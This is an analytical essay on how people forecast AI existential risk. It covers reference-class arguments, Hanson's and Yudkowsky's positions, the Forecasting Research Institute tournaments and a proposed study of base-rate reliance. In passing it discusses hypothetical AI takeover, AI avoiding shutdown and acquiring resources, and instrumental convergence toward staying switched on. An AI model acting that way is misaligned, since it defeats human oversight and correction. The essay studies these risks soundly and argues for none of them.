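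Hanson's reason is that AI would be well integrated into the human economy. This distinguishes AIs from aliens and from some of the past cases, since hunter-gatherers mostly lived outside the societies that displaced them. He is therefore consistent, and the charge that he uses base rates selectively fails. But integration may protect people less than he hopes, since it did not protect horses. His low estimate of takeover depends on people keeping the property and political power that horses never had, and we can't tell from growth rates whether they will.

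### Two positions on the pessimists' side

Yudkowsky denied in 2005 that there was any outside view of when AI would arrive, and he dislikes reference class tennis, but he often argues from human evolution. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he points out that natural selection optimised humans only to spread their genes, yet humans do not pursue that goal for its own sake, and many use contraception. He infers that training an AI system to achieve a goal does not ensure that the system will want that goal.

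Yudkowsky can defend this by distinguishing a counterexample from a base rate. If someone claims that optimising for a goal always produces a mind that wants that goal, a single exception refutes the claim, however different AI may be from an ape. His argument is weaker when he expects the same result from AI. He acknowledges that evolution is the only known case, but adds that there are theoretical reasons to expect a repeat. If evolution were a reference class with one member, the formula for small records, (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), would give a 75% chance of a repeat, and Laplace's rule would give 67%. Both are far below the confidence implied by the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the rest of that confidence has to come from the theory.

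So Yudkowsky can cite evolution without playing the reference class tennis he rejects, as long as he treats it as an illustration of a cause. Critics can dispute that cause directly by pointing out that natural selection could change only genes, which then built brains that learned for themselves, whereas training adjusts an AI system's network itself. He should also accept that finding his mechanism more convincing doesn't make his argument from one case much stronger than Hanson's argument from four. In 2010 Hanson asked him to defend his abstractions by their reliability and record, and that request applies to "optimisation" too.

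Yudkowsky's own forecasting record is a harder test. He accepts that a student's record of finishing late outweighs the student's reasons for thinking this time will be different. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, applies a similar argument to him. It presents evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, and that he has not obviously learned from the mistakes.

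The post also gives two reasons to take Yudkowsky seriously: he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else, and he developed many of the original arguments. The author later wrote that a second version would either drop the claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. The post is therefore tentative evidence. But one person's forecasts about the future of technology resemble one another far more than the growth of brains resembles the growth of farming, so they come closer to Yudkowsky's own standard for a usable class. He could fairly object that the list is short, or that mistakes he made when very young reveal little about him now. He could not ignore the list altogether without making the kind of exception he refuses to allow the student.

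Critics complain that *AI 2027* extends trends in AI capability but ignores the long history of failed predictions of doom. As usually stated, this complaint confuses two questions. Capability trends are evidence about what AI will be able to do, while the failed predictions are evidence about how far to trust people who predict disaster, and someone can take both seriously. The AI Futures Project did acknowledge the history when it admitted that it could have picked the panic over Halley's Comet as its example instead of COVID-19, but that admission doesn't show whether the history lowered its estimate of the danger.

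A fairer symmetry check compares one trend with another. If the steady economic growth that the commenter Larks relied on continues, AI will not transform the economy within a few years. *AI 2027* relies on the much shorter record of AI progress and predicts a break from the longer record of economic growth. One possible reply is that growth has been steady because human researchers and workers have set its pace, and that AI able to do their jobs would change this.

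By that reasoning, any trend could be extended for as long as its causes last. This applies to AI too, where progress has depended on spending that cannot keep multiplying for ever. The authors do not simply extend the line for AI capability either, because they expect AI research to speed up as AI does more of it. They say that nothing in their model is discontinuous, and compare it to Mount Everest, which rises gradually at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. The slope comes from their account of self-improvement, and no past trend shows whether that account is right. They weaken their case if they let readers think that the straight line on the chart establishes it.

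They are sometimes less careful with adoption figures. After citing the study of doctors who use ChatGPT and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, they add that the numbers will never be this low again. That is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor could cite true figures that hardly changed in a year. Their example of teenage drivers is more careful than it looks. One case is enough to show that learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years, but it doesn't help predict when a machine will learn as fast. The obvious record to use for that is the slow progress of self-driving cars.

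The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have moved their dates both earlier and later. The later dates they gave during 2025 were awkward for a group known for that scenario, and they would not have published them if they accepted only the evidence that suited them.

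## Are there "outside-view reasoners"?

Some people attribute the disagreement about AI to a difference between two kinds of reasoners. One kind trusts the record of similar cases and expects the future to look roughly like the past. The other trusts arguments about how things work and takes seriously events that have never happened. If this is right, superforecasters think AI is unlikely to cause extinction mainly because of how they reason about everything, rather than because of evidence about AI.

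The explanation depends on three claims:

1. People differ in how heavily they rely on base rates.
2. The difference is stable, so someone who relies on base rates to forecast elections also relies on them for epidemics and for AI.
3. This difference, more than any belief about AI, explains why people's estimates of the risk are so far apart.

Someone could accept that people differ in their use of the outside view without accepting that the difference is consistent across topics, or that it determines what they think about AI. All three claims also depend on "taking the outside view" being a single habit.

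### One label for many habits

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that the term "outside view" covers many different methods. Two years earlier, after studying the research on superforecasters, he had urged people to use the outside view far more. He then noticed how many different things people were calling by that name, and made two lists from his memory of hundreds of conversations.

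| What people call the outside view | What people call the inside view |
|---|---|
| Counting outcomes in a reference class | Working out how the parts of a system produce a result |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for choosing that trend |
| Averaging several methods, with weights chosen by feel | Using any model at all |
| Deferring to a large group, such as the experts in a survey | Deferring to a few trusted people |
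| Adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias | Imagining in detail what would happen |
| Distrusting claims that sound weird | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Starting from a prior, which may be pure intuition | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines |

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and had estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her model is an inside view compared with extending the trend in economic growth, because it describes what drives AI progress, but an outside view compared with taking the word of someone who runs an AI company.

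Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. Even without that figure, the lists support his main complaint, which is that people use the good reputation reference class forecasting has earned to justify other habits. For example, someone who suspects that their friends expect AI too soon may add a few years to their own estimate and call this the outside view. But they chose the size of the correction by intuition and considered only one of the biases that might affect them. In Kahneman's curriculum story, by contrast, the correction came from the record of other teams.

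This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify outside-view reasoners. Suppose three people all think AI extinction very unlikely. One counted past inventions, another relied on a survey of experts, and another thought the idea sounded like science fiction. Each might claim to have taken the outside view, though they used different methods. If a new survey found that experts had become alarmed, only the person who relied on the survey would have a strong reason to change their mind.

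Some readers thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One reviewer wrote that remembering to take the outside view had often led to better predictions, and that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy," yet nobody proposes dropping them. The reviewer would only have asked people to pause and say which method they meant. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice.

Another reader suggested that the habits on the outside list look for patterns while those on the inside list look for mechanisms, a distinction that explains most of the two lists. For example, some people have argued that AI will soon match humans because it reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the power of insect brains. A person who looks for mechanisms would ask what insects can do and how their brains do it. A person who looks for patterns might notice that Bostrom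 wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s, and that the roboticist Hans Moravec had also compared the machines of his day to insects. If people keep having this impression, the impression is weak evidence about the latest machines.

An outside-view reasoner would be someone who gives more weight than most people do to the record of similar cases, and less to an account of how the present case works. This definition makes the claim about outside-view reasoners testable. The distinction is a matter of degree, as Hanson said of inside and outside views in 2010, and it does not imply that either approach is better.

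### Who uses base rates

Psychologists have studied this with puzzles like the following one, which Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky made famous. A cab hits someone at night. In that city 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness names the colour correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was blue is

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2),

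or 41%. Most people answer about 80%, as if the mix of cabs did not matter. In another version, the two companies have about equally many cabs, but green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the typical answer drops to about 60%. People pay more attention to the base rate when it seems to say something about the cause, perhaps that the green company hires reckless drivers. So the same person might use a base rate in one puzzle and neglect it in another.

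In *Who Uses Base Rates and P(D/~H)?* (1998), Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested who uses such information in two experiments with more than 900 people. P(D/~H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false, such as the 20% chance in the cab puzzle that the witness calls a green cab blue. People who saw that this figure mattered scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and reasoned better on other tasks, but people who thought the base rate mattered did not. So people differ in whether they use base rates, but in puzzles like these intelligence alone does not explain the difference.

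In other work from the same year, they found a different pattern when a statistic competed with a vivid story, as when a car buyer has to weigh a survey of owners against a friend's bad luck with the same model. People who preferred the survey tended to have higher scores on university entrance tests, with a moderate correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4. This suggests that using base rates is more than one skill, and not a single trait that applies everywhere, because cognitive ability predicted it in one kind of problem and not in the other.

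Forecasting tournaments test the habit in more realistic conditions. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of tournaments on world politics funded by American intelligence agencies. The organisers randomly chose some forecasters to receive less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes. The trained forecasters' Brier scores (the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and what happened) were 6 to 11% better than the untrained forecasters' scores.

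The training taught several techniques together, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from comparison classes, and Chang and colleagues said that later work should separate them. But if an hour of teaching can change how people forecast, using base rates is partly a learned skill. Someone who uses them because of a course may be no more naturally inclined to do so than anyone else. The questions were also about events like elections and treaties over a year or less, for which forecasters can usually find a comparison class that others will accept.

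### The 2022 tournament

The most relevant evidence about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and epidemics. They worked in teams, gave written reasons for their forecasts, and could win money for persuading others. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

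These results could fit the idea of two kinds of reasoner, since superforecasters have a reputation for starting from base rates. But both groups used base rates when they had good ones. Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that they gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed more about nuclear war, engineered epidemics and AI, where the feared event had never happened.

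The forecasts for natural epidemics fit particularly poorly with the idea that superforecasters are outside-view reasoners. Alexander calculated from past centuries that the base rate for a severe epidemic by 2100 was about 20%. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%. Both groups were probably right to go below the historical figure, because medicine has improved. But if the superforecasters stuck to the record, their forecast should have been the closer of the two to 20%. Even here the forecasters had to choose a reference class, and they disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust the evidence for the early ones.

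Their reasons for doubting AI risk do include reference classes. According to Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI and whose account Alexander quotes, many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They also mentioned technologies such as the internet, which had raised economic growth less than people predicted. McCluskey accepted that people had overstated AI progress for decades, but thought they had recently started to understate it, which is unusual for an industry. He had difficulty explaining why he believed this. He guessed that about half the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century.

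Disagreement about AGI timing alone explains little of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose to 1%, still a third of the estimate AI experts had given without that assumption.

The tournament also produced the best available evidence that people's forecasts reflect some trait that is stable across topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. The trait could be reliance on base rates, but it could equally be general pessimism or membership of a community that worries about all these risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. More than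 half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual in other ways. A commenter on the announcement suggested that they were more open to strange ideas, but nobody had tested their personalities.

Some of the difference may also come from how people express small probabilities. In FRI's survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction fell by nearly a factor of a million when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 15 million, instead of a percentage. The examples people saw also changed, which may have caused some of the drop. Tournament participants are plausibly much less susceptible, as an FRI employee expected, but the two groups' estimates for AI differed only by a factor of eight, so even a much weaker effect could matter.

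*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, offers a different explanation for why neither group moved the other much in four months. It suggests that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence impartially, but less puzzling if they had been looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, it reports that people who thought AI very risky gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

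The overestimates are good evidence that these people spent much of their time with others who agreed with them. The extreme long-range forecasts are more ambiguous, because someone who believes that only far more capable AI will be dangerous should expect little trouble soon. But if Karger and colleagues are right, the same person forecasts less carefully when feedback is far away than when it is near, so a question's time horizon would matter as much as the kind of person answering it.

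Neither group has proved better at forecasting so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examined 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. On some AI questions, the superforecasters predicted slower progress than occurred. They expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

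The tournament therefore measured people's conclusions, their accuracy and their skill at predicting other people's answers. It also collected thousands of written reasons. But the organisers grouped people by profession and track record, not by how they reasoned, so the headline results can't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning style.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. FRI expected the 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and other well-informed people, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. For eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum and in video calls, where they had to summarise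 each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues counted only extinction or a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe, so a future in which billions of people lived under AI control would not qualify.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
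|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, last forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
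| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The participants hardly converged, and much of the change in their estimates had nothing to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. The sixth had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, and so changed their mind because of a base rate, although the concerned group supposedly distrusts base rates.

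Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Forecasts for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds, and tested the 33 most promising that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

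The researchers found larger differences in beliefs about the longer term. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are all beliefs about AI or about the world it will enter. Over a thousand years the two groups expected almost the same amount of harm, though the sceptics thought the danger would take centuries longer to arrive, so the sceptics did not dismiss unprecedented disasters.

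Rosenberg and colleagues also thought they saw a deeper difference. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments that depend on several theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and some said that reference classes were less useful for AI than for other topics. Both groups practised deference, one of the habits on Kokotajlo's lists, but they deferred to different people. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would cut their own from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics would learn more from superforecasters changing their minds.

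This is the closest anyone has come to observing outside-view reasoners in an argument about AI, but the researchers did not test how anyone used base rates. They drew their account of worldviews from forum posts, calls and a survey. They also chose participants because of their conclusions, so the two groups could differ in many other ways. On why one group trusts theory and the other trusts precedent, they wrote, "We do not know why". They noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more reliably and spent more time on each question, and suggested studying personality. A version of the study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

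One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum pointed out that nobody knew whether the concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they did so only for AI, their reasoning might be special pleading. Another reader suggested that their position on AI led them to reason this way. Nobody has ever built AGI, so a sceptic can point to the record, but anyone who expects a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it would happen, even if they don't generally like theory. Someone replied that this doesn't help the concerned side much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and these ones had failed to persuade people with good records. That may be true, but "long arguments about the future" is also a reference class, and nobody in the exchange had counted the cases in it.

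### Explanations from beliefs about AI

Two studies from 2025 looked for the source of the disagreement in people's beliefs about AI. For one of them, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Their answers fell into two clusters, one describing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

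Field measured experts' beliefs and familiarity, not how much they relied on base rates. The link with familiarity could run in either direction, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. But his clusters fit the comparisons each camp prefers, which are electricity for those who see AI as a tool and the arrival of humans for those who see it as an agent. Neither choice requires a special style of reasoning.

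*Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 paper, used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the speakers mainly disagreed about whether people can design complex systems to behave as intended or whether unplanned behaviour will emerge. On jobs, they mainly disagreed about whether theories based on past technologies still apply. The paper found little disagreement about moral values on either subject.

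This comes closer to studying reasoning than a survey does, because it records the steps between a speaker's premises and conclusions. But it does not measure how much weight each speaker gives to base rates across different subjects, and podcast guests may give the reasons that sound best. Language models may also misread rambling arguments. If the findings are right, they count against the idea that one difference in style explains the whole debate, because whether the past is a good guide was central to the disagreement about jobs but not to the one about extinction.

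### When the same habit gives opposite answers

The main objection to the idea of an outside-view reasoner is the reference class problem, because two people who rely equally on base rates can still choose different classes. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides used precedent. The sceptics pointed to the usual pace of change, and the concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both sides also agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI will kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer.

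Concerned people also had a version of the sceptics' argument about long chains of events. One concerned participant, whom the researchers called Teshi, explained that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five items, each with an even chance of happening. Multiplying the chances on the sceptics' list gives about a 3% chance of extinction. Multiplying those on the other list gives about a 3% chance of survival, and so about a 97% chance of extinction. The results differ because sceptics assume humanity survives if any item on their list doesn't happen, while concerned people assume it dies out.

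A simple formula shows what is left of the idea. Suppose a person's forecast is an average of a base rate *b* and an estimate *m* from their understanding of the case, with weight *w* on the base rate:

*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *m*.

An outside-view reasoner is then someone with a high *w*. The examples in the table use invented numbers.

| Person | Weight on base rate | Base rate | Estimate from own understanding | Forecast |
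|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares AI with past inventions | 0.8 | 0.1% | 10% | 2% |
| Compares AI with the arrival of humans | 0.8 | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Relies heavily on the record | 0.9 | 1% | 30% | 4% |
| Relies on it half as a guide | 0.5 | 1% | 30% | 16% |

The people in the first two rows have the same style and understand AI in the same way, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 20 because they chose different reference classes. Those in the last two rows differ only in style, and their forecasts differ by a factor of four. So even if people differ in how much they rely on base rates, and this affects their estimates of AI risk, the choice of class could still matter more.

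The weaker claim that people differ by degree is much easier to defend than the claim that there are two kinds of people. It fits Stanovich and West's finding that differences depended on the type of problem, and Chang and colleagues' finding that an hour of training improved forecasts. It is also consistent with the examples of McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI, and the concerned participant who changed their mind because of an extinction rate. But no study has yet measured *w* for the same people on several subjects and compared it with their estimates of AI risk.

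### How to test it

Researchers could measure how much weight each person gives base rates without mentioning AI. They would recruit people regardless of their views on AI and give them finished cases that few people remember, such as tunnel projects, drug trials, films and local elections. For each case, the researchers would supply the reference class and its base rate, ask for a forecast, then supply details about the case and ask again. People whose forecasts moved less than others' after reading the same details would be giving the base rate more weight. Because the researchers supply the reference class, the measurement would not depend on which class each person would have chosen.

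The researchers could then check whether someone who relies heavily on base rates for tunnels also does so for elections. If people's reliance on base rates hardly matched from one subject to the next, the idea of a stable trait would be wrong, whatever it predicted about AI.

Next, participants would say whether they think of AI as a tool or an agent, how soon they expect it to surpass people, and which past cases it most resembles, and then estimate the risk. If style explains the disagreement, the weights should still predict the risk estimates among people who hold the same beliefs about AI and choose the same class. The researchers could also compare the weights with estimates of nuclear and biological risk, to find out whether reliance on base rates explains why the tournament's estimates were correlated.

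A randomised stage would help to separate cause from effect. Half of the participants would be trained to use comparison classes, as the forecasters in the intelligence tournaments were, and would then estimate AI risk again. If the popular account is right, the training should lower most estimates. If the choice of class matters more, the training should pull people towards the class they had already chosen. Those who compare AI with past inventions would become less worried, some of those who compare it with the arrival of humans would become more worried, and the gap between the two groups could widen.

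The study would need many more people than the 22 in the adversarial collaboration. With 22 people, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship between style and risk estimates only if the correlation were about 0.57 or higher. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, they would need about 194 people. FRI recruited nearly that many for its 2022 tournament, but comparing people who share the same beliefs about AI would require more.
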